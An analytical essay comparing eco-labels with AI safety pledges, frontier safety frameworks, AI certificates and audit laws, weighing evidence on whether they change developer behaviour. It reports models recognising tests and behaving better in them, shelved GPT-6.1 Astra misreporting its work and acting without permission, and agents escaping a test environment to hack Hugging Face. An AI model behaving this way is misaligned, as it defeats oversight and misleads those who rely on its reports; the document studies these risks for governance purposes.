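MSC has 624 certified fisheries, while only sixteen companies signed the Seoul commitments. The statistical methods that work for forests will mostly fail with so few companies. The earlier example needed about 65 matched pairs, and the world has fewer than 65 frontier developers. Each developer also has more bargaining power than a fishery. Losing a lobster fishery changes little for MSC, but an AI label that lost the two largest developers would cover far less of the market, so its owner would find it hard to refuse them an exception.

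AI also changes much faster than fishing. An MSC certificate lasts five years, and a developer may replace its models several times in that period. Cihon and colleagues recommend building certification around criteria that stay relevant, such as ethics training for developers, and updating the technical criteria as the technology changes. But the lasting criteria are mostly about people and procedures, and a company can meet them while releasing a dangerous model. Experts from other industries told CDEI that certification has to be robust but able to change. If a developer rewrites its rules every few months, often for good reasons, it would be harder to detect when it weakens them.

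The lack of an agreed measure of safety may be a bigger problem. *Wild-caught fish populations targeted by MSC-certified fisheries have higher relative abundance* compares certified fish stocks with uncertified ones, which is possible because scientists estimate the size of both. Nobody has a similar estimate of how close each AI developer is to a disaster.

Test results are a poor substitute for measuring real-world outcomes. Surveying a fish stock does not change its size, but Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026) point out in *Closing the AI Trust Gap* that capable models increasingly recognise tests and behave differently in them. A test before release also assesses the model at only one point in time, and people may later use it in ways that nobody tested.

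Certification could stop being useful for very capable systems. Cihon and colleagues note that if AI matches or exceeds people in many domains, people might be unable to make the corrections a failed assessment calls for. Certification would then have to happen during development, while people could still act on the result.

### When most of the risk is at a few developers

The worst AI harms are expected to be rare and very large, which changes how much a label achieves by improving its members. In an invented example, ten developers could each cause a major accident. Eight are careful and have a 0.25% chance of causing one in a given year. Two are careless and have a 4% chance each. If the accidents are independent, the chance of at least one in a year is:

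```
1 − (1 − 0.0025)⁸ × (1 − 0.04)²  ≈  9.7%
```

| What changes | Chance of an accident in a year |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 9.7% |
| All eight careful developers halve their risk | 8.8% |
| One careless developer halves its risk | 7.8% |
| Both careless developers halve their risk | 5.9% |

If the eight careful developers join a label and it halves their risk, the total risk falls by less than one percentage point, even though the label covers 80% of the industry. Getting one careless developer to halve its risk would reduce the total by about twice as much. The label would have to remove all risk from the eight careful developers to match that.

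Partial participation does more good in fisheries than in AI. A certified stock can stay healthy while a badly run fishery on another coast collapses, so improving eight stocks out of ten helps a lot. If eight out of ten AI developers were careful, a large enough accident at one of the other two could still harm everyone, including the careful developers' customers.

Leakage could also cancel the gain. If the label slows its members and the careless developers rush to take the members' customers, each raising its risk from 4% to 4.5%, the total returns to 9.7%.

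Carelessness is the only source of risk in the example, but a careful developer with the most capable model might be more dangerous than a careless one with a weak model. A label that attracted the developers with the strongest models could therefore reduce total risk quite a lot, even if they were all careful already.

Nobody knows the real probabilities, and waiting for accidents is a poor way to learn them. With the original risks, the chance of five years without an accident is 60%. If both careless developers halve their risk, it rises to 74%. Five years without an accident would therefore be only weak evidence that a label was working.

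### Why AI labels might do better than eco-labels

Because there are so few frontier AI developers, a label's effects would be harder to measure statistically, but the companies would be easier to supervise. MSC's certifiers must cover hundreds of fisheries, some with thousands of boats. An AI labelling scheme could fund a long, expensive audit of every frontier developer each year, and journalists, researchers and former employees could watch the same few companies. Campaigners could also single out the worst developers, as they did with the timber companies in Chile. In the invented example, this pressure would be much more useful than recruiting another careful developer.

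AI tests are also easier to repeat than environmental measurements. In Gujarat, a plant's pollution could have changed between the audit and the repeat visit. A second team can run the same test on the same version of a model, as many times as it needs to average out random variation. This would make invented or selectively reported results easier to expose. *AI Governance through Markets* (2025) cites a list of 43 "questionable research practices" that misrepresent what AI systems can do, which gives a second team many problems to look for. Repeating a test would not help if the model recognises that it is being tested, because both teams could get the same misleading answer.

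Rechecking also requires access. Researchers can test many public models without asking the developer, but *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that companies' terms of service make some researchers fear losing their accounts or facing legal action.

The third advantage is that many of AI's customers are large businesses. A bank buying an AI system can demand documents and employ people to read them, whereas a shopper spends a few seconds choosing fish. Papakonstantinou and colleagues, who advocate AI certification, use the example of SOC 2, a voluntary standard for independent audits of how service companies protect customer data. Large buyers began to demand it from their suppliers, which made it almost compulsory without a law. In the joining model, such buyers raise the benefit b, as American retailers did in Chile.

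Buyers of this kind might welcome help. Papakonstantinou and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of 56 people working in venture capital, in which 73% thought companies with stronger responsible-AI practices were likely to do better financially, but only 27% felt their own firm had expertise on the subject.

So far, though, demand for AI certificates seems limited. Malta's government launched a voluntary certificate for AI systems in summer 2020 but had received no applications when Cihon and colleagues wrote in 2021. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *AI Certification Working Group Report 2024* still listed weak market demand among the main gaps, along with doubts about whether the standards were ready.

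SOC 2 also deals with an easier problem, because it protects the buyer's own data. A bank has good reason to insist that its AI supplier keeps records secure and gives accurate answers, but much less reason to pay extra so that the supplier's model cannot help a stranger make a weapon. Large customers may therefore push AI companies to take reliability and privacy seriously but put little pressure on them to address the dangers that safety frameworks cover. Expert buyers don't guarantee honest audits either, since the complex securities that rating agencies misjudged were sold largely to professional investors.

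## Testing the predictions on AI companies' voluntary commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) did the most thorough check on the White House commitments in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators, such as whether a company rewards outsiders who find flaws in its AI systems. They gave each of the 16 signatories a point for every indicator on which it had published enough evidence of compliance by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator, agreed on 76% of them, and settled the rest with their two co-authors.

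The average score was 53%. OpenAI came top with 83%, and Apple, which signed a year after the first companies, came last with 13%. Results on single indicators varied even more:

| Promised practice | Companies that earned the point |
|---|---|
| Report what its models can do | 16 of 16 |
| Join a forum for sharing information | 16 |
| Report which uses its models are unsuitable for | 15 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 |
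| Share non-public information with the government | 2 |
| Test models for all the risks the commitments name | 2 |
| Give trust and safety teams real power | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
| Help citizens understand AI | 0 |

Companies did worst on securing their model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The average score on this commitment was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies got zero.

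The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that signed that September averaged 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better, which would be a selection effect. But the gap may reflect the size of the developers rather than when they signed. Six of the first seven signatories belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of large developers, and they averaged 74%. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37%, below the second group's average.

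### What the scores leave out

In terms of the selection identity, the study measures only signatories' conduct at one date. It has no scores from before 2023 and none for companies that didn't sign. The commitments could therefore account for all of another company's 37% and none of OpenAI's 83%, if OpenAI was already doing everything it got credit for.

The scores also measure disclosure, although only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything. A company may guard its model weights well and sensibly say little about how. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and add that some signatories mostly don't develop models, so they have few weights to protect. The 17% is therefore weak evidence that security was poor. Other scores are probably too high. Signatories averaged 92% on marking AI-generated audio and images, but half of them made no models that produce either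 and got most of these points automatically. The eight that did averaged 84%.

A better study could apply the same 30 indicators to earlier dates, since web archives keep old versions of companies' pages. The baseline would have to predate the companies' talks with the White House, to catch anything they changed in preparation. The study would also need to compare how much the signatories changed with how much similar developers that did not sign changed.

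Few non-signatories are suitable for comparison, so it would also help to compare, within each company, the practices it promised with similar ones that the commitments left out. If companies adopted the promised practices faster, the promise may have been the reason. This comparison has its own selection problem, because the companies agreed the text with the government and could have promised what they already planned to do.

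Wang and colleagues suggest an easier, partial remedy for future pledges: after six months, each company would report what it has done about each promise and whether it did anything differently because of the pledge. Companies would still be judging for themselves what they would have done without the pledge, but they would have to name a change that outsiders could investigate.

### Who published a safety framework after Seoul

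The Seoul commitments of May 2024 are a better test because they included a deadline for publishing a document. According to Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, each signatory agreed to publish a safety framework identifying which risks it would consider intolerable, and to release the details of these thresholds before the next summit, in France in early 2025.

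Sixteen companies signed at first and four joined later. By March 2025, twelve had published a framework, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Sorting the companies by when they signed gives this picture:

| | Had a framework before the Seoul announcement | Published one by March 2025 | Published none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 16 signatories | 3 | 7 | 6 |
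| Four later signatories | 2 published one by March 2025 (before or after signing) | | 2 |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published the three early frameworks. Google DeepMind released its own only four days before the announcement and may have timed it for the summit, so arguably only two should count as earlier. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* notes that, of the six original signatories without such a framework, IBM had summarised its existing practices and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices, but neither document is a plan for severe risks.

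So 13 of the original signatories had no framework when they signed, and seven of them produced one within ten months. It is hard to say how many would have done so anyway. Three frameworks appeared in the roughly eight months before Seoul and nine in the ten months after it. At the earlier pace, about four would have appeared in those ten months, so the commitments perhaps caused or hastened the other five. This estimate is rough because interest in such frameworks was growing and companies may have been copying the leaders.

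Publication stalled after the deadline, which makes an effect more plausible. xAI's first draft dates from February 2025, the month of the French summit. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the twenty signatories still had no framework in November, so the total had not changed since March. If a general trend had been driving publication, a few more frameworks would probably have come out in those eight months, though every company willing to write one may already have done so.

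The companies that did not sign are less informative. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI, grades nine leading companies. Seven of them signed the Seoul commitments, and five of those seven have published a framework. The two non-signatories, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, have not. But three of the five frameworks predate the announcement, so signing could have made a difference only to the other four signatories. Two of those four, Meta and xAI, then published frameworks. Both non-signatories are also Chinese, and none of the three Chinese signatories had published a framework as of November 2025, so a company's country explains the difference at least as well as whether it signed.

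### What the frameworks commit companies to

A company can keep its promise to publish a framework even if the framework is weak. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all twelve frameworks on 65 criteria, drawn mostly from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so the low scores are only partly due to the difficulty of the subject.

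A framework should specify which safeguards each level of danger requires, and commit the company to pausing if it cannot provide them. But all twelve companies scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would accept. They used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them, and often wrote that they "may" take a step rather than that they will, so nobody outside the company can show that it has broken such a rule.

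Some of the strictest promises came from companies with less at stake. On 16 of the 65 criteria, a company outside the five leading developers scored best. For example, G42, an Emirati company, scored best on outside audits because it promised one every year. Stelling and colleagues note that companies outside the frontier may face less pressure to keep their written commitments. Similarly, a small fishery can promise to stay under a catch limit that its boats could not reach.

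The grades in the Future of Life Institute's index, which seven outside experts awarded on evidence up to June 2026, are similar. On safety frameworks, Anthropic got a B−, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C−. xAI, which has a framework, got a D, and Alibaba Cloud, which has none, got a D−, so publishing a framework made a difference of about a third of a grade at the bottom of the table. The experts were judging documents more than conduct. Anthropic and Meta say they have carried out most of what their frameworks describe, but nobody has independently verified this.

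### How the frameworks have changed

Developers revise their frameworks much more often than the MSC revises its standard. METR's *Published company policies* lists eight versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy between September 2023 and May 2026, four of them in the last four months of that period. Recent revisions at the three leading developers have made some parts stricter and others looser:

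| Developer | Added or made stricter | Dropped or made looser | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Version 3.0 (February 2026) | Outside reviews of its reports on risk | A promise to pause on its own became a promise to consider pausing, depending on competitors | Published at length |
| OpenAI, 2025 update | Separate reports on whether safeguards are good enough | It may adjust requirements in response to competitors; a programme to look for new kinds of risk disappeared | Competitors' behaviour, for the first change |
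| Google DeepMind, later versions | Manipulation, misaligned models and models used inside the company | Earlier promises to pause no longer have any real force | No clear justification for some of the weaker wording |

Companies have mostly added commitments about what they study and report, while the most important commitments they have weakened or removed are about when they would stop. Changing a promise to pause into a promise to consider pausing lowers its score from 3 to 1 on the four-point scale for scoring versions. The Future of Life Institute found that Meta had also weakened its promise to pause.

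Anthropic argues that if one careful developer stops while the others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the world may end up no safer. This is leakage, and in the invented example with ten developers it could cancel the whole benefit of a label. The index's experts reply that if every developer's rules depend on what its competitors do, all of them can weaken their rules together. A promise to pause matters most in a race, which is when a conditional promise would probably lapse.

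Both sides may be right, in which case the problem is that each company makes its promises alone. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed the option of a pause that would bind several companies, including American and Chinese ones, on terms that outsiders could verify. These endorsements are consistent with Anthropic's argument, but the companies give up nothing by making them until everyone else agrees.

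Developers weakened their promises to pause while their models were approaching the capabilities that could have triggered a pause. This fits prediction 3, that schemes relax their rules when the rules begin to constrain members. An earlier revision fits it more closely. In May 2025, about a week before first applying its next level of security, Anthropic narrowed the range of employees that level had to be able to stop from stealing a model. The timing alone doesn't show bad faith, since the old rule may have been badly designed. Published reasons help outsiders tell the difference. Stelling and colleagues credit Anthropic with giving extensive reasons for Version 3.0. By contrast, xAI's August 2025 revision dropped a commitment to let outsiders test its safeguards and changed "would" to "may" in many places without a clear explanation.

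### The models that OpenAI delayed and shelved

Two decisions by OpenAI in 2026 are evidence against prediction 3. In August, OpenAI told Axios that it "cannot rule out" that a model called Astra had critical hacking capabilities. It expanded safety testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On 3 September, it released the model as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra as the first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework, and says OpenAI strengthened its protections accordingly.

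In this case a burdensome rule finally applied, and OpenAI seems to have followed it without loosening it first. But the rule delayed the release by only weeks, and OpenAI itself decided that the new protections were sufficient.

The second decision is the best example so far of a developer giving up a product for safety. OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but the Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that the company had scrapped the release. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the paper that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and more likely to press on with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*). OpenAI confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI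 Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

GPT-6.1 Astra was better than earlier models at finishing difficult tasks without help, so OpenAI gave up something of value. An eco-label sceptic would have expected it to lower the bar. But several things besides a public commitment could explain the decision:

- The model may have been a bad product. A business does not want an agent that misreports its work and exceeds its instructions, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to hold it back.
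- Shelving it was fairly cheap. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra that same month and two more models the week before, as Gangwar (2026) notes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. It also expected its future models to be even more capable than the shelved one, according to Zeff.
- Another accident would have been unusually damaging. Agents that OpenAI had created had recently broken out of a test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI paused much of its model development for two weeks afterwards, according to Seetharaman, a journalist who reported on the incident in September.
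- Restraint was good publicity. Earlier that month the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had joined calls for slower AI development, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

The faults Jain described also differ from the capabilities, such as hacking, for which the Preparedness Framework sets thresholds. The decision is good evidence that OpenAI's internal tests can stop a release, but much weaker evidence that a public promise stopped this one. A harder test would be a model failing the same checks when OpenAI had no other new model to sell and a competitor was ahead.

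### Responsible Care, a pledge without auditors

The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme is an example of how a pledge without outside checks can go wrong. The American industry's trade association required its members to adopt the programme's principles and codes of practice on pollution and safety after the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. At first the programme had no outside audits, and members that ignored the codes faced little risk of punishment.

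*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared the toxic emissions of members with those of other chemical companies, using figures that American factories must report to the government. Members tended to pollute more than other companies in the same line of business. After the programme began, they also improved more slowly than non-members.

This is the reverse of the usual selection effect in eco-labels, where the better producers join, probably because nobody checked a company's conduct before it joined. In the joining model, there is then no compliance cost to keep bad performers out, and a company with a poor reputation has the most to gain from membership. The result shows that a whole industry can sign up to good principles without cleaning up any faster than its neighbours. It does not prove that Responsible Care made its members worse, since they may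 have differed from other companies in ways that also slowed their progress. The trade association later made outside certification compulsory.

The White House and Seoul commitments have no outside auditors either, so free riding is a serious risk, and it would be harder to detect. King and Lenox could detect it only because the government published emissions every year for both members and non-members. Nobody has comparable figures for AI developers. Disclosure scores could keep rising even if signatories were becoming safer more slowly than other developers.

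### Rating the first three predictions

Prediction 1, that the first developers to join already do most of what a scheme requires, looks doubtful for pledges. At least 13 of the 16 original Seoul signatories had no safety framework, the main thing they promised to produce, when they signed. The prediction comes from labels that audit producers before admitting them, whereas any company can sign a pledge. Selection may instead affect which signatories follow through. All five leading developers among the original signatories now have a framework, compared with five of the other eleven. The White House scores are consistent with the prediction, but only earlier scores for the same companies could confirm it.

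The evidence gives **moderate support** to prediction 2, that developers meet cheap requirements and miss costly ones. Every White House signatory described what its models can do, which also helps market them, but only two tested for all the risks on the list. After Seoul, twelve companies wrote frameworks, but none set out clearly how much risk it would accept. Two results are exceptions to the pattern, since no company earned the point for educating the public about AI, which is fairly cheap, and companies did well on marking AI-generated images, which takes real technical work. Nobody ranked the promises by difficulty in advance, which weakens the test. The White House scores also count only what companies disclosed, so they cannot show whether companies neglect costly promises or just say less about them.

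Prediction 3 has **partial support**. Developers have weakened the promise that could cost them most, to stop on their own for as long as it takes. They have been more willing to keep rules that delay a model by a few weeks, at least at OpenAI in 2026. On this evidence, a developer's safety framework is a fair guide to the precautions it will take before a release, but a poor one to whether it would stay stopped while competitors continued.

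## Testing the predictions on AI certificates and outside audits

A certificate should be better evidence than a pledge, because someone outside the company has done some checking. But nobody seems to have published a study that compares certified AI companies with similar uncertified ones, or that follows companies from before certification to after it. So there is no direct evidence yet that an AI certificate has changed how any company behaves. Indirect evidence can come from how the schemes work, who pays for them, and what happened with similar schemes.

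### What each scheme checks and who pays

ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how a company manages its AI work, is the most established AI certificate. The company chooses and pays its certifier, and the system of certifiers is new. Sensiba, an American audit firm, says the US accreditation body ANAB approved its first certifier for this standard in September 2024. Amazon's cloud business AWS announced its certificate two months later. The rules specific to these certifiers, described in iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC 42006:2025*, came out in 2025, after the earliest certificates.

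The AWS certificate covers four services, including Bedrock, through which customers use AI models. AWS's first follow-up audit, in November 2025, ended with no findings. That could reflect good management or a lenient auditor, as could a short list of FSC correction requests.

It is hard to say how many companies hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. ISO's count for 2024, as summarised in GlobalSTD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025), leaves it out, though it covers 16 other standards, including one with 1.47 million certificates and another with 26. AI CERTs, a vendor with an interest in the market, names AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Anthropic among the holders.

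AIUC-1, which the start-up Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched in 2025, is more directly concerned with how a product behaves. It certifies AI agents, systems that carry out tasks for a user. According to Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, it has more than 50 requirements, including some on unauthorised actions and "prompt injection" (hijacking an agent with instructions hidden in what it reads). AIUC retests the agents every quarter between yearly audits.

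AIUC combines nearly all the roles that MSC keeps apart. It writes the standard, approves the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificate and sells the insurance that the certificate makes available. The vendor chooses the audit firm that collects the rest of the evidence. The vendor also decides which of its agents to submit, so a vendor with five agents could certify the safest one and advertise the result, much as a salmon company can certify its best farms first.

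AIUC's founders argue that the insurance keeps them honest, because they lose money if a certified agent causes damage. The argument is reasonable, and eco-label certifiers face no comparable risk. In the earlier condition for leniency, V > q × L, the insurance raises L, the certifier's loss from a wrong pass, but only for harms that lead to a claim. If an agent leaks a client's data, the client will probably demand compensation, but if it helps a stranger commit fraud, the victim may never find out which agent was involved.

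The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary code, not a certificate, that sets out how developers can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Developers must obey the Act whether or not they sign the code. One of the code's commitments requires developers to say who is responsible for overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the process works. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) shows that the interpretation of this commitment was still being worked out in October 2026, more than a year after the code came out. Until that is settled, outsiders will struggle to show that a developer has broken the commitment.

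The code is backed by a public authority, the Commission, which since 2 August 2026 has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The EU's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information three weeks later (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

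Unlike an auditor that developers pay, the UK AI Security Institute gets its money from taxpayers and does not depend on developers for income. The British government set it up in 2023 to test advanced models. In May 2024 it reported that all five models in one round of testing were highly vulnerable to simple tricks for getting round their safeguards. An auditor that relied on those developers for work might have been slower to publish that. But the institute did not name the models, so buyers could not use the result to choose between them. Developers also decide how much access the institute gets, so one that dislikes its findings could give it less next time.

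| Scheme | What someone checks | Who chooses the checker | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The company's procedures | The company | The company |
| AIUC-1 | An agent that the vendor selects, and the controls around it | The vendor chooses the audit firm; AIUC runs the technical tests | The vendor |
| EU code of practice | Whether the developer meets its duties under the AI Act | The AI Office does the checking | The public |
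| UK AI Security Institute | What a model can do and how well its safeguards hold | The institute does the checking | The public |

### When a model recognises the test

Public funding does not help with models that recognise tests and behave better in them, a problem for any certificate based on testing. The measured rate of bad behaviour is then too low:

```
measured rate = true rate × (1 − share of tests the model recognises)
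```

Suppose an AI agent exceeds its instructions in 5% of real tasks, and a certificate allows at most 2%. If the agent recognises 80% of the tests, follows its instructions in all of those, and behaves as usual in the rest, it will exceed its instructions in only 1% of the tests and pass.

Test recognition can also distort comparisons over time. If one version of the agent recognises half the tests and the next recognises nine in ten, the measured rate falls from 2.5% to 0.5% even though the agent's conduct in real tasks hasn't changed. Researchers comparing agents before and after certification could mistake this drop for an effect of the certificate. The model may have learned that tasks which look like tests call for extra care, so the drop can occur without any intent to deceive.

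ISO/IEC 42001 largely avoids the problem, but only because it does not depend on testing a model.

### The privacy seals that attracted worse websites

The closest precedent in software is a set of seals that websites displayed in the 2000s to show that they respected visitors' privacy. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) examined whether sites with a seal deserved more trust than other sites. It used ratings from SiteAdvisor, a company whose automated systems signed up to websites to see how much junk email followed, and installed the programs those sites offered to look for spyware. Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

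Among roughly half a million of the most popular sites, 924 had a seal from TRUSTe, the best-known issuer.

| | Rated trustworthy | Rated untrustworthy | Share untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sites with the TRUSTe seal | 874 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Sites without it | 515,309 | 13,148 | 2.5% |

Sites with TRUSTe's seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. A seal should raise a visitor's trust only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. In Edelman's data, about 17 in every 10,000 trustworthy sites had the seal, compared with 38 in every 10,000 untrustworthy ones. This could be because TRUSTe's members ran complicated sites with more ways to fail an automated check. But the seal still went with lower trustworthiness when Edelman looked only at sites with sign-up forms or downloads.

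In reply to an earlier version of the study, TRUSTe (2006) said that 12% of applicants failed and that every certified site had to change something before certification. Both sides could be right, because TRUSTe asked sites to disclose how they used personal data but had no rule against bundling spyware with a download or sending hundreds of emails a week. A site could have rewritten its privacy policy to get the seal and kept sending junk mail. The seal might also have affected the privacy policies themselves, but Edelman did not measure this.

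Selection probably ran backwards here for the same reason as in Responsible Care, where nobody checked applicants and those with poor reputations had the most to gain. The joining model can show this if the benefit of a seal varies between sites. Suppose the fee is 2 and nobody checks applicants, so that joining requires no changes:

| Type of site | Number | Benefit of the seal | Joins if nobody checks | Joins if qualifying costs dishonest sites 10 |
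|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous and honest | 60 | 1 | No | No |
| Unknown and honest | 30 | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Dishonest | 10 | 6 | Yes | No |

Without checks, 25% of the sites with the seal are dishonest and none of the others are. If dishonest sites would have to make changes costing 10 to get the seal, none of the sealed sites are dishonest, compared with 14% of the rest. Stricter checks can therefore make sealed sites more honest than the rest, rather than less, without changing how any site behaves.

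Edelman also looked at BBBOnLine, a stricter seal that examined applicants in more detail. Only 3 of its 287 sites were untrustworthy, compared with about 7 expected at the general rate. The difference could be chance, but there is no sign that the seal attracted worse sites. BBBOnLine was also slow to approve applicants and later stopped accepting new ones.

TRUSTe's membership got worse over time. By SiteAdvisor's later ratings, none of its 28 members in January 1998 were untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of its 1,554 members in January 2006. Edelman suggests that visitors learn slowly, so later members can profit from the reputation the first ones built. For AI, this means a certificate's first holders are a poor guide to its eventual quality. Like TRUSTe's early members, the early holders of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates include some of the best-known companies in their industry.

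AIUC-1 should be harder to abuse than a seal that relied mainly on sites' own statements, because it includes quarterly tests. The risk of abuse is greatest for requirements that a vendor can meet with documents alone. Zeltser says these include some of the requirements on safety and effects on society.

### Whether labels sway users and business buyers

Early evidence suggests that people like the idea of AI labels. Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023), in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, surveyed 302 people in Switzerland about hypothetical uses of AI. Respondents rated their trust in each use from 0 to 100, read about a label for digital services, and then rated the same uses again as if the AI had earned the label.

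| | Without the label | With the label |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, high stakes (such as medical diagnosis) | 49.4 | 58.5 |
| Trust, low stakes (such as music suggestions) | 66.7 | 73.3 |
| Willingness to use, high stakes | 52.9 | 61.3 |
| Willingness to use, low stakes | 71.5 | 76.2 |

These increases are probably larger than a real label would produce, because participants didn't have to pay for anything and the survey had just drawn their attention to the label. The survey also had no control group that gave both ratings without seeing the label, so some people may have raised their scores because they guessed what the researchers were looking for. The gap between what shoppers say and what they buy is wide for food labels, and there is no obvious reason for AI to be different.

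Even if the effect is real, a lax label might have raised trust just as much, because the respondents had no way of knowing how strict the audits were. This is why a worthless seal can be profitable. Some of the 12 people whom Scharowski and colleagues interviewed separately worried that a label without accuracy figures could lead to "blind trust". They also wanted auditors with no financial ties to the companies they audit, which none of the private AI certificates provides.

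More recent evidence about business buyers comes mostly from sellers. Fieldguide (2026), which makes AI software for accounting firms, announced its AIUC-1 certificate as proof that its agents work safely in "high-stakes" settings. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, now recognises AIUC-1 holders in its public registry of providers. So vendors and their industry bodies expect buyers to care, but neither announcement shows that a buyer chose a certified product over another or paid more for it. Zeltser writes that the clearest reason to get the certificate "would be buyers asking for it", which suggests that vendors can't yet count on such demand.

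The evidence for older seals is somewhat better. Edelman cites a 2003 study by Baye and Morgan in which merchants on a price-comparison site could charge more without losing customers if they had a seal. An AI certificate could therefore plausibly earn its holder money, whether or not it makes the product safer.

### From voluntary checks to legal ones

American states have begun to require what the larger developers had promised voluntarily. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 apply their main duties to developers that make the most capable models and have more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The laws differ mainly in how they check compliance, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) and Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

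| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits from January 2028 |
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
| Independent audit | No | No | Yearly |

New York's bill originally required audits too, but legislators removed the requirement after months of negotiations in which the industry had a lot of influence, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

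The Illinois audits have some good safeguards. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The developer must give the auditor whatever material it reasonably needs and publish the report within 30 days. The report must describe the auditor's methods and any conflicts of interest.

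Fixing the fee in advance does not remove the risk of audit capture, because the developer still chooses and pays the auditor. The audit provisions set no minimum fee and don't require developers to change auditors or have anyone repeat the auditor's work. Developers may also redact the report, including the copy they send to the state, to protect trade secrets or security. Auditors in Gujarat's old system reported false readings even though they were accredited and rotated.

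The audits also test whether a developer has followed the law and its own safety framework, not whether its models are safe. The framework must cover ten topics, but the law sets no maximum level of risk, so a vague framework will be easier to comply with than a precise one. Developers could therefore respond to the audits by making their frameworks vaguer before 2028, but they would have to publish a justification for any significant change, which would make the change easier to spot.

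The penalties are small for companies of this size. Illinois fines developers at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a developer with $20 billion in revenue, the first fine would be at most 0.005% of a year's revenue, while the EU's maximum fine would be 3%, or $600 million. A damaging audit report may cost a developer more in lost customers than in fines if the report is honest and not too heavily redacted.

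### The dispute over unlicensed evaluators

In October 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would have independent evaluators check developers' models. It would require the evaluators to register with the US Commerce Department and report any imminent risk to it within 72 hours. Developers could pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

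Critics objected that anyone could become an evaluator. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) points out that evaluators could certify themselves and that the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI warned that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". A rival bill, the FRONTIER Act, would instead require the largest developers to use licensed evaluators, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50.

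Bullock's warning fits what happened in Gujarat, where audits sold for less than proper measurements would have cost. It also applies, less strongly, to Illinois, where the law doesn't require a licence either but does require an auditor to have "demonstrated competence" and experience of working with experts on the safety of frontier models.

Licensing would keep out evaluators that lack the skill to do the work, and the others would risk losing their licenses if a regulator caught them being lenient. They would still have a reason to please the developer, as long as the developer could choose among several licensed firms. On this point, the FRONTIER Act would improve on Anthropic's draft but would not fully solve audit capture.

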